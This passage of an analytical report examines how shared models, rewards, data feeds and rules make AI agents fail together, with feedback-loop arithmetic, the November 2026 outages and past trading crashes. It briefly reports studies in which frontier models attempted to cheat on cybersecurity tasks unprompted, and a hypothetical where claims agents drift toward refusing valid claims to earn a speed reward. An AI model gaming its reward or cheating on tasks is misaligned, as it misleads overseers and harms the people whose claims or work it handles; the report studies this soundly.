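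The evidence that models from different companies share errors is much stronger than the evidence that shared data is the reason, because neither team could observe what all these models had learned from. Overlapping training text is a plausible explanation, but some developers may also have trained on other models' output or used similar methods to teach their models to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues found that the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and saw little sign that a different architecture would help.

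Chen also found that using models from different providers reduced the correlation between their errors only modestly. Among 15 recent models on a mixed set of questions, the average correlation was 0.53 for models from the same provider and 0.46 for models from different ones. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Some pairs may have less correlated errors than these averages, but a company would have to find them by testing.

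Programs written by AI show a similar pattern. *N-version programming* is an engineering practice in which separate teams write the same program, in the hope that their bugs will differ. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tried this with AI agents writing in Pascal, Python and Rust. The researchers could calculate a correlation for 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and in 81 of those pairs both programs failed exactly the same tests. Many other pairs, including some from different agents, had distinct failures. A misleading or difficult requirement could also have produced the matching failures, because all the agents were solving the same problem.

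### The same target, data feed or rule

Suppose three insurers build claims agents on three different models and reward all of them for closing claims within a day. Refusing a claim is quicker than asking the patient for a missing scan, so all three sets of agents gradually refuse more claims. Counting a claim as open if the patient appeals would probably help, whereas replacement models under the same reward would soon develop the same flaw.

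Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results that pass a check, and NIST, the US standards institute, warns that models can converge on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each, and all five attempted to cheat without being prompted to, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The institute describes its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. The models came from more than one company, which suggests that the tasks offered a temptation to cheat and that similar training had left all five inclined to do so.

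A shared data feed can mislead agents whose models and objectives are sound. If a forecasting service counts a holiday week twice, agents that order stock for 300 retailers may all buy too much, whatever model each one uses. The over-ordering should start and stop when the feed's error does, and agents that rely on their own sales records should avoid it. A shared collection of documents that agents search for answers can have the same effect. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for having several AI agents approve risky changes to computer systems, treats a common document collection, model family or set of instructions as a reason to expect correlated failure unless measurements justify a lower estimate.

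Regulations and standards can impose the same flaw on firms that otherwise have nothing in common. If a regulator required every insurer to use one list of treatment codes, and the list omitted stroke rehabilitation at home, every compliant agent would refuse such claims. An auditor checking any one insurer would find nothing wrong. Someone would notice the mistake only by looking at insurers outside the regulator's reach.

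Microsoft's certification programme left a related gap in the CrowdStrike case. It tests each new version of the sensor with whatever files are current at the time, so the February version's certification could not cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote in July. Any security company that sent out similar files between certifications would have had the same gap. A rule about results leaves more room for variety, because firms can meet it in different ways. For example, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority points in *CrowdStrike outage* to its requirement that firms be able to keep important services running in severe but plausible scenarios.

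### Alike by default, or because it pays

Unlike the agents discussed so far, some agents have a reason to resemble one another. For instance, a purchasing agent whose owner judges it against competitors' costs has a reason to buy whatever those competitors buy.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that separates this motive from existing similarity. They asked 16 language models and 301 people to name a city, a colour, a month and nine other things. One group only had to give a valid answer. A second was offered a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and a third for giving a different one. The people could win real money, while the models' instructions only described a reward. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

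| Players | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

People agreed more than twice as often when they were rewarded for matching each other. The reward raised agreement between copies of a model by only 14 percentage points, because the copies already agreed 58 percent of the time without it. Removing an incentive to conform would therefore reduce agreement much less among the copies than among the people.

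Copies did worst when they had to avoid each other. Two players picking one of the twelve months at random would match about 8 percent of the time, and two picking cities at random would almost never match. The models often reasoned in writing that they needed an obscure answer, but copies that reason alike can settle on the same one. When told to differ, copies of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 11 percent of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 27B did so 93 percent of the time, about as often as when told to match. Such matching could be a problem for agents that need to spread out, such as delivery agents choosing between roads.

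Naming a city is very different from managing a supply chain, and field evidence is still limited. Ballestero and colleagues cite one study that found increasing similarity in cryptocurrency markets once traders had access to generative AI, and another that found no such increase when AI took part in bargaining.

### Why copies may still differ

Companies can make copies of a model behave less alike without replacing it. In the same experiment, agreement fell under all three sets of instructions when the researchers gave the models different personas or raised the "temperature" setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

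*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, which tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in four scenarios, found that cheating is also highly sensitive to changes in the prompt. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep it under control. Differences in prompts probably make agents vary more between companies than within one, because a company is likely to give all its agents the same instructions. If those instructions are bad, they are another flaw that all the company's agents share.

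Randomness in agents' answers only partly keeps them from repeating the same error. Suppose each agent wrongly refuses a stroke patient 70 percent of the time. A second agent would then accept three in ten of the patients the first refused, but the rest would be refused by both. Randomness also complicates measurement, since a single run may produce an answer the model rarely gives. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) addresses this by sampling each model's answers repeatedly and counting how many pairings of runs contain the same wrong answer.

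Agents must also encounter a case that exposes the flaw. A routine Windows notification could crash any machine that had CrowdStrike's file, so machines worldwide failed within a short time. The twelve-session rule does harm only when a stroke patient needs a thirteenth session. An insurer with mostly young customers might rarely see the problem, and even at a large insurer the refusals would be spread over the year.

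Agreement on a benchmark may overstate agreement at work, where agents have different customers, tools and instructions. But a multiple-choice benchmark can also hide joint failures, because with four options to choose from, a large group of models will nearly always include one that guesses correctly. When Chen gave 52 models 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right. Chen then removed the options from 79 such questions and asked for free answers, and every model failed on the same 10 (12.7 percent).

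Five language models graded the free answers, and errors that the graders shared could account for some of the ten. The sample is also small, so the true rate could be anywhere from 6 to 22 percent. Still, an ordering agent that must come up with a quantity is much like a model answering without options. A better test for companies would be to give the same real cases to agents from several firms, each with its usual instructions, tools and data.

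## How a shared error grows into a large failure

The damage from shared errors depends on their consequences as well as how often they occur. If a thousand shops each order one crate of lettuce too many, they may simply throw away a thousand crates. But the extra orders could also jam a warehouse, raise the price that every shop's agent reads the next morning, or enter the sales records used to train next year's agents.

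### Limited capacity, tight coupling and speed

Suppose a warehouse can unload 100 trucks an hour, and 400 shops use agents that always send a truck at opening time. All 400 trucks arrive at eight, and the warehouse finishes unloading the last one at noon. The queue also delays drivers whose shops don't use the agents. If the agents spread the same trucks evenly over eight hours, 50 would arrive each hour and hardly anyone would wait.

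How much a delay matters depends on coupling, a term the sociologist Charles Perrow used in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last with little slack in time, stock or substitutes. A factory with ten days of parts in stock can survive two days of mistaken orders, while one with four hours of parts stops the same morning. Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex, because small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. He was describing accidents that begin with several different faults rather than one repeated fault, but in both cases slack gives people time to step in.

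Slack is useful only if people can act before it runs out. Suppose a bank has $2 billion in cash and needs 12 hours to borrow more. If worried customers withdraw $100 million an hour, the cash lasts 20 hours and the loan arrives in time. If the customers' AI agents all misread the same rumour and withdraw $100 million a minute, the cash runs out in 20 minutes, long before the loan arrives.

*Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that AI agents could speed up bank runs until they "unfold in minutes". Banking Dive reports a similar warning from Congressman Bill Foster, who said that with such agents, the 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank could have taken seconds instead of hours. Both warnings were hypothetical.

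### Feedback and its multiplier

Feedback occurs when agents' actions change the signal they all react to. Suppose 100 trading agents each sell 80 shares for every dollar the price falls, in a market where selling 10,000 shares lowers the price by $1. If a mistaken sale lowers the price by $1, the agents sell 8,000 shares, which lowers it by another 80 cents. That fall leads them to sell 6,400 more, which lowers it by another 64 cents, and so on.

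The loop gain, k, is the share of a disturbance that the agents' reactions add back in each round, here 0.8. If the first shock is d, the total fall is:

Total = d + kd + k²d + k³d + …

Multiplying both sides by k gives the same series without its first term:

k × Total = kd + k²d + k³d + …

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (1 − k) × Total = d, so for any k below 1:

Total = d / (1 − k)

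| Loop gain | Total fall from a $1 shock | Rounds to reach 90% of it, counting the first shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | $5 | 11 |
| 0.95 | $20 | 45 |

The total fall rises steeply as k approaches 1. Twenty more agents of the same kind would raise k from 0.8 to 0.96 and the fall from $5 to $25. Once agents' errors are correlated, adding more agents barely changes their average error, but it can greatly change the size of a cascade. Agents that react differently make the cascade smaller. If 50 others each bought 80 shares for every dollar the price fell, they would cancel half the selling, k would drop to 0.4 and the fall would end at $1.67.

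The number of rounds determines how much time there is to intervene. At a gain of 0.95, stopping the agents after ten rounds would limit the fall to about $8. Stopping them by then is easy if a round takes a day and very hard if it takes a millisecond.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, estimated a gain of this kind for AI use among large American investors. They multiplied the share of investors using AI (about 0.70), the correlation between the AI systems' signals (about 0.60) and the strength of the feedback from prices (about 0.28), then divided by how far trades move prices. The gain was between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18 to 54 percent larger. In their model, correlated signals without feedback make prices more volatile but do not amplify the resulting losses (the multiplier is exactly 1).

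That estimate is rough. Meng and Chen inferred the feedback from how slowly gaps between prices and underlying values close. Their data on investors' holdings are quarterly, so a cascade lasting minutes would not show up. Their formula also gives a higher gain when each trade moves the price less, but in the example above a smaller price impact would weaken the cascade.

If the gain stays at 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before and the total fall has no limit. Real cascades end because the gain drops as agents run out of shares to sell and other investors start buying once the price looks cheap. Suppose the gain starts at 1.2 and drops by 0.2 each round until it reaches zero. An initial fall of $1 is then followed by falls of $1.20, $1.20, $0.96, $0.58, $0.23 and $0.05, for a total of about $5.21 including the first $1. With a constant gain of 1.2, the price would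 have fallen by about $12.90 after the same number of rounds, and each fall would still be larger than the last. A cascade that ends can still be ruinous, since a fall of $5.21 would wipe out most of the value of a $6 share.

In some systems the gain rises as the cascade spreads. Suppose ten servers split their traffic equally, each running at 80 percent of capacity. If one fails, the other nine run at 89 percent. A second failure brings the remaining eight to exactly 100 percent. A third would push the last seven to 114 percent, and they would all fail.

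### When repeated errors look like evidence

People may drop a check that would have caught an error because several agents agree. Suppose one insurance claim in 100 is fraudulent, and a fraud agent flags 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and 10 percent of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 claims, it flags 90 fraudulent and 990 honest ones, so a flagged claim has about an 8 percent chance of being fraudulent. If three agents with independent errors all flag a claim, that chance rises to 88 percent, but if the three are copies that always agree, it stays at 8 percent. An insurer that assumed the copies' errors were independent, and refused every claim they all flagged, would refuse 11 honest claims for each fraudulent one.

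People can make this mistake without AI. When JPMorgan Chase's systems slowed on 16 November 2026, the complaints site Downdetector received thousands of reports about Chase and more than 1,000 each about Bank of America, Wells Fargo and U.S. Bank. News agencies named all four banks, according to IBTimes UK's *Chase Bank Outage*. But many of the reports may have had the same cause, because customers of other banks who paid someone at Chase could see the delay in their own bank's app. Wells Fargo may have had a separate problem, since two broadcasters reported a notice on its website that online banking was unavailable.

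Retraining can pass an error on to agents that never had the original flaw. Suppose the health insurer drops its twelve-session rule and trains a new model on old records to predict how much physiotherapy patients need. The records show most stroke patients stopping after twelve sessions, because the insurer stopped paying. The new model then predicts that twelve sessions are enough, and it looks accurate when tested against the same records.

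Meng and Chen describe a similar "competence illusion" in markets, where AI systems learn from prices that their own earlier predictions have moved. In their model, human investors also lose skill while they rely on AI, so a market can become dependent on AI more easily than it can reverse that dependence. Meng and Chen assumed this loss of skill, so their model gives a reason to look for it in real firms but is not evidence that it has happened.

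### Fast spirals and slow pile-ups

In a fast spiral, feedback causes the damage within minutes or days. In the 2010 Flash Crash, for example, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in under an hour. In a slow pile-up, each error is final and the harms add up, as when a government sends out wrongful debt notices or an insurer refuses valid claims. The size of a pile-up is the number of errors per day multiplied by the number of days until someone stops them.

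Errors that pile up without feedback can easily outnumber those amplified by a feedback loop. If 100 initial errors enter a loop with a gain of 0.95, meaning each error causes 0.95 more on average, the total reaches 2,000. A rule that produces 100 wrongful refusals a day, with no feedback, reaches 2,000 in 20 days and 36,500 in a year.

People usually notice a spiral quickly, because prices or traffic leave their normal range, but they may have little time to stop it. A pile-up leaves plenty of time to act but is harder to notice, since every day looks like the one before. Stopping the agents also does not help the people they have already refused, so someone must find and reopen those cases. Supply chains fall in between, because orders can grow through feedback but each round may take weeks.

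### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email service, American air traffic control, Chase and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency. American officials said they had found no sign of a cyberattack. According to a Washington Sun report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, Wall Street executives and the NSA told members of Congress that the outages happened because organisations had rushed to fix flaws that AI models had found in their systems. The report relies on three unnamed people, and the explanation fits some of the outages much better than others.

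The number of patches has risen sharply. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October, up from about 170 a year earlier. Forlini (2026) reports in *A failure of implementation* that Bank of America assigned 1,000 contractors and 3,000 of its own staff to patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. In Vicens and Anand (2026), *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages*, a security executive says that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing.

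| Date | What failed | Explanation given | Evidence of rushed security patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 email | A defect in a July fix, extra traffic and missing servers | None; the fix went out over several weeks |
| 13 November | Air traffic control network | A router installation | None |
| 16 November | Chase | A software bug | Second-hand and disputed |
| 17 November | NSA internal network | Patching | Good on patching, weaker on haste |

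The NSA's failure has the clearest link to patching. Mint's *NSA outage* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did not come back up after the NSA patched vulnerabilities discovered in October. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) reports that the patches were for PHP, software that runs websites, and that it is not known whether AI or a person found the flaw. The NSA's statement, carried by WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*, referred to "scheduled routine maintenance", which does not sound rushed.

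An FBI official traced Chase's outage to a software release earlier that day, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that botched security patches had contributed to both the banking outages and the NSA's. The head of the agency that regulates national banks called Chase's outage "an isolated incident". The spokesperson and the regulator could both be right, since a hurried patch could break one bank's systems without any connection to the other failures. An ordinary upgrade could also have caused Chase's outage.

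According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft introduced the defect behind its outage in July, in a fix that it released gradually rather than rushed, and that ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's tests had mostly used weaker machines with fewer processor cores, on which the defect was less severe. On 12 November, the chat service Teams switched its traffic to the gateway servers that also handled email, while nearly 14 percent of those servers were out of service for an unrelated reason.

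Microsoft's systems then sent requests from failed servers to the remaining ones, overloading them, and in less than two hours more than 80 percent of servers were unresponsive, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. When engineers restarted servers, the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again. The outage lasted almost 24 hours. It was close to the kind of accident Perrow described, because a routine switch, a shortage of servers and an old defect combined, and rerouting meant to protect users spread the failure. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft now plans to make its failure zones smaller and change how it distributes traffic.

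The air traffic failure began while a contractor, L3Harris, was replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable in Arkansas. Bryan Bedford, who heads the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told Congress that a technician forced through a router installation without knowing the new line was faulty, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. L3Harris instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Both say that messages then flooded the network. Older equipment became unstable as it received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and the problem reached 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centres, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*.

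This failure may also have involved a shared flaw. Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* reports that a setting switched on by default contributed to the flood, although 68 earlier installations of the same device had caused no trouble. As a precaution, the FAA disabled the broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers.

The consulting firm Anderson Economic Group estimated losses of roughly $7 billion from the Microsoft outage and $1.9 billion from the halted flights, according to CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026). These two failures were the most expensive that week and the least connected to flaws found by AI.

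The timing of the outages may be a coincidence. Walker (2026) reports in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that Downdetector received nearly 6 million problem reports from the United States in the week to 16 November, the most in a year, but recorded only three major outages in 30 days, compared with a typical five. If major outages occurred at random at a rate of five a month, about one week in nine would have three or more. But that calculation ignores severity, and these outages included the longest nationwide halt to flights since September 2001.

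#### A shared flaw or a sound decision?

At most, AI gave many organisations the same reason to hurry, and some of them then broke their own systems in different ways. None of the explanations so far involves one patch that broke several organisations' systems, as CrowdStrike's file did in 2024, and no one has shown that AI agents chose or installed the changes that failed.

This is not quite a crowding flaw either. Kleinberg and Raghavan's two firms hired weaker candidates because both used the same ranking, but a patch that brings down a bank's computers would probably have done so even if no other bank had patched that week. Simultaneous patching could still do extra harm if organisations compete for the same specialists, or if a service and its backup fail on the same day, but there is little evidence that either happened in November.

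Observers disagree about whether the haste was sensible. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the outages were a "failure of implementation", because people approve patches without seeing which other systems the patches affect. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considers the disruption necessary, like closing a cracked bridge for repairs before it collapses. Vicens and Anand cite a count of 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4 percent. That share would presumably be higher if companies had patched less, and nobody can be sure in advance which flaws attackers will choose. Even so, the low share suggests that companies could fix the most exposed systems immediately and test the other patches properly.

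A surge in patches would make outages more common even if companies installed each patch as carefully as before. A company that installs 50 patches a month, each with a one in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, can expect one outage every 20 months. If it has to install 1,000 a month, it can expect an outage every month. Companies facing the same surge would all have more outages in the same period.

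Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond saying that patches had caused outages. Chase and the NSA could find out whether haste caused the outages by running the failed changes through their full normal tests on a copy of the old system. If the tests catch the fault, more time would have prevented the outage. If they miss it, as Microsoft's did, the tests need to change.

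## Trading failures before today's AI agents

Exchanges record every trade, so investigators can reconstruct a market failure in far more detail than anyone has reconstructed the outages of November 2026. Four failures between 1987 and 2012 involved trading by fixed rules, without the flexibility of today's AI agents. Three of them spread across many firms, and in the fourth, one broker repeated the same error millions of times.

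### October 1987: selling because prices had fallen

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6 percent, still its largest one-day percentage fall. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan set up to investigate, found that the slide had begun the week before, after news of a large trade deficit and of a tax bill that hurt the shares of likely takeover targets. In its view, mechanical selling by investors who used portfolio insurance then helped turn the slide into a crash.

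Portfolio insurance was a trading rule, not a contract with an insurer. Investors such as pension funds used it to limit their losses by moving money out of shares as prices fell and back in as they rose. Suppose a fund has $90 million in shares and must never drop below $60 million. Under a simple version of the rule, it can hold shares worth three times the gap between its value and that floor. The gap is $30 million at first, so the fund can keep all its money in shares. If prices fall 10 percent, the fund is worth $81 million and the gap shrinks to $21 million. The fund can now hold only $63 million in shares, so it sells $18 million, a fifth of the amount it started with.

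One fund could do that without anyone noticing. But investors were protecting $60 billion to $90 billion of shares this way, a former member of the task force's staff recalls in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*. If they had all followed the rule above, they would have had to sell $12 billion to $18 billion of shares after a 10 percent fall. The S&P 500, a broader index, fell by more than 9 percent in the week before the crash. Carlson (2007) explains in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that portfolio insurers ended that week with sales still to make, and that some other traders anticipated this and tried to sell first.

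On the Monday, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of stock, and three sold the equivalent of another $2.8 billion in stock-index futures, contracts that gain or lose money as the index moves. The ten largest sellers of futures, many of them portfolio insurers, accounted for half of the trading volume, excluding trades by market makers (dealers who regularly both buy and sell). The selling pressure spread from futures to the stock market through index arbitrage, in which traders buy futures and sell the shares in the index when the futures are cheaper. Lower share prices then produced more sell signals from the insurers' models.

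This was a crowding flaw. Each portfolio insurer relied on being able to sell quickly at close to the current price, which one investor could realistically do but all of them together could not. The task force called this an "illusion of liquidity", where liquidity means the ease of trading without moving the price. Carlson cites a Wall Street Journal article from a week before the crash that already reported concerns that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks".

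Not everyone agreed. The CFTC (1988), the US futures regulator, examined the "cascade theory", in which portfolio insurance and index arbitrage reinforce each other and drive prices down. It concluded that the theory explained at most a brief, limited adjustment between futures and share prices, which resulted from the wider fall in prices rather than causing it. The GAO, which audits for Congress, blamed a mixture of economic, political, psychological and trading factors in its *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988).

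Sceptics can also point to falls in other countries, since portfolio insurance was mainly an American practice. Bernhardt and Eckblad's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* describes exchanges around the world plunging within hours. That is good evidence that prices would have fallen without portfolio insurance, but weaker evidence of how far. Some foreign markets fell steeply on the night after New York's crash, presumably in part because of it. In the United States, portfolio insurers usually traded futures, which lost 29 percent on the Monday, while the S&P 500 lost about 20 percent. Delays in stock trading may explain some of the gap.

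A trading halt the next day came close to an experiment. At 12:15 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) suspended trading in index futures, and shares in New York began to rise. When futures reopened just after 1:00, shares fell again. Carlson attributes the rise partly to less selling by portfolio insurers and partly to the absence of futures prices that had kept signalling further falls. A sustained recovery began later that afternoon, as companies announced share buybacks. The Federal Reserve's promise that morning to supply cash to the financial system also helped. Portfolio insurance most likely deepened a fall that had other causes, though how much it added is still disputed.

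### August 2007: the same positions in many funds

In the week of 6 August 2007, some hedge funds that chose shares by computer model suffered unprecedented losses. Many were "market-neutral", meaning that they bought shares their models rated as cheap and sold short a similar value of shares rated as expensive. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. A general rise or fall in the market should hardly affect such a fund, because one side gains roughly what the other loses.

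Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, proposed that at least one large portfolio of this kind had to be sold quickly, possibly because a lender demanded more cash. Funds with similar portfolios then lost money and came under pressure to sell too.

Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money, owns $400 million of shares and has sold another $400 million short. A larger fund with the same positions closes them quickly, selling the shares both funds own and buying back the shares both have sold short. If the shares they own fall 2 percent and the shares they have sold short rise 2 percent, the first fund loses $16 million, leaving it with $84 million of its own money. Its lender allows $4 on each side for every dollar of that money, so the fund must shrink each side to $336 million by selling $56 million of shares and buying back $72 million. Those trades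 move prices in the same direction again, and the next fund takes a loss.

The buying and selling largely cancel across the market as a whole. An outsider watching only an index might see nothing unusual.

Khandani and Lo, who did not have the funds' own trading records, used a database of hedge-fund returns and simulated a simple strategy of the same type. In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) simulated portfolios built on five common ways of valuing shares and also used data on individual transactions. Their results suggest a burst of selling from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening until 1:00 p.m. From 8 August, traders who would normally have bought from hurried sellers also seem to have withdrawn. The simulated strategy in the first paper recovered sharply on 10 August, which fits forced selling better than bad news about the companies.

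The reconstruction is persuasive but indirect. It doesn't identify the first seller, and several funds could have decided separately to reduce their risks on the same morning. If one fund's sales forced the others to sell, the losses spread by contagion through prices. But the contagion spread because the funds held similar portfolios, so the event involved a shared policy in either case.

Each fund's risk model could easily miss this danger because it included only the fund's own positions. Suppose a fund owned $400 million of shares that together traded $2 billion a day. If it sold them over two days, its sales would be a tenth of normal volume, and the model would rate the position as easy to sell. If 20 funds each held the same position, they would have $8 billion to sell, and selling it all in two days would take twice the normal volume. Past prices were little help either, because the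 models' data included no earlier episode of this kind.

### 6 May 2010: the Flash Crash

By the early afternoon of 6 May 2010, worries about Greek debt had already pushed American share prices down. Shortly after 2:40 p.m. the main indices dropped another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. Staff at the futures regulator (CFTC) and the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

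At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it held against a fall in price. The report did not name the seller, but the Los Angeles Times (2010) wrote that officials had confirmed it was Waddell & Reed, a Kansas company. Its program aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. Offers to buy E-minis had already shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

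High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first contracts. They prefer to hold very few contracts, so they soon resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, and the program sold faster because it responded only to volume.

The 9 percent rule turns this into a feedback loop. If each contract the program sells leads to five contracts of trading in all, the program sells 0.45 more in response (9 percent of five). If each leads to 12, it sells 1.08 more, so the selling speeds up on its own. The loop could not make the program sell more than 75,000 contracts, but it could make it sell them faster. Within the previous year, the same company had carried out a sale at least as large, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more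 than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes this time.

The E-mini fell 3 percent in four minutes, then another 1.7 percent in 15 seconds. In those last seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, and offers to buy shrank to $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, although the program kept selling until about 2:51. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts before the pause and sold more than half of its total while the market was recovering, so the size of the order cannot have been the whole cause.

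The worst price falls in individual shares came later. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check for faulty data or excessive risk. So many paused at once that buyers for some shares disappeared. Orders to sell at any price were then filled at "stub quotes", offers to buy for as little as a penny that dealers post only because exchange rules require them to quote a price. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier. Still, more than 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. Most of the others were back to normal prices by about 3:00, once firms had checked their systems and resumed trading.

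Each of those pauses was prudent on its own, but together they removed the buyers everyone was counting on. A safeguard, like a trading strategy, can therefore fail when many traders use it at once.

#### Did the fast traders cause it?

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, tested this with the exchange's records for more than 15,000 accounts. They classified 16 of these as high-frequency traders, which together handled about a third of E-mini volume on the three days before the crash. On those days and the day of the crash, the group's combined holdings stayed below about 4,000 contracts, so it could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. As prices fell, the relationship between price changes and the group's buying and selling was statistically much the same as before, while for slower market makers it changed.

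The fast traders therefore seem to have been following their usual policy when they sold about 2,000 contracts during the steepest part of the fall. Even on calm days they tended to buy just before prices rose and sell just before prices fell, unlike a traditional market maker, who buys when others want to sell. Anyone reviewing their software before 6 May would probably have found it working as its owners intended.

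This study and the official account are not fully independent. The regulators based part of their account on an early version of the study, and all four of its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

Comparing the order for 75,000 E-minis with total trading volume understates its importance, because much of that volume consisted of the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. In testimony for the CME, Duffy (2010) maintained that the exchange's markets had functioned properly and reported that traders exchanged about 1.6 million E-minis in the hour of the crash. The order was less than 5 percent of that. But between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors who were adding to theirs bought. That gap is the better figure to compare with the fast traders' limit of 4,000.

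Kirilenko and colleagues report that Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the seller's program never accepted an existing bid and only posted offers for others to take. They also cite a contrary finding by Menkveld and Yueshen that half of the seller's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best price available.

Menkveld and Yueshen present evidence in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* that arbitrage between trading venues broke down, leaving a large seller dependent on the buyers at one venue. According to a summary by INSEAD Knowledge, the stocks whose prices first diverged between venues were also the first to crash. Their explanation adds to the official account more than it contradicts it, because a large order does more damage in a market cut off from other buyers.

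Five years after the crash, American authorities also blamed Navinder Sarao, who traded from a house near Heathrow Airport. They accused him of "spoofing", or misleading other traders by placing orders he intended to cancel. *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"* (Peterson, 2015) puts his alleged profits at $40 million. Fortune (2016) reports that a study co-written by former SEC commissioner Joseph Grundfest examined trading by the millisecond and found it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash. The study found the earlier official explanation consistent with the data.

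### 1 August 2012: Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its order router, a program called SMARS, divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled the regulator's case against the firm, describes how the router came to send millions of unintended orders.

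The fault lay in Power Peg, a function in SMARS that Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. In July 2012, programmers added a feature for a new scheme at the New York Stock Exchange and reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

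The scheme opened on 1 August. Seven servers handled its orders correctly, but on the eighth the switch started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that the customer's order was complete. From 212 customer orders, SMARS made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. This left Knight with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in the shares of 80 companies and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

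Knight had several chances to prevent or limit this. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. As the losses mounted, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Restoring an older version is often a good way to stop a fault, as it would have been for CrowdStrike's file, but Knight's older version contained the fault.

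#### Why the market survived

The loss left Knight short of capital, and its parent company combined with a rival, GETCO, the following July. The wider market kept operating, although Knight's trades distorted some prices. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10 percent. Other firms ran different software, so the 4 million errors were confined to Knight. Much of what Knight lost went to the traders on the other side of its trades. If many brokers had shared the fault, fewer firms would have been able to take the other side.

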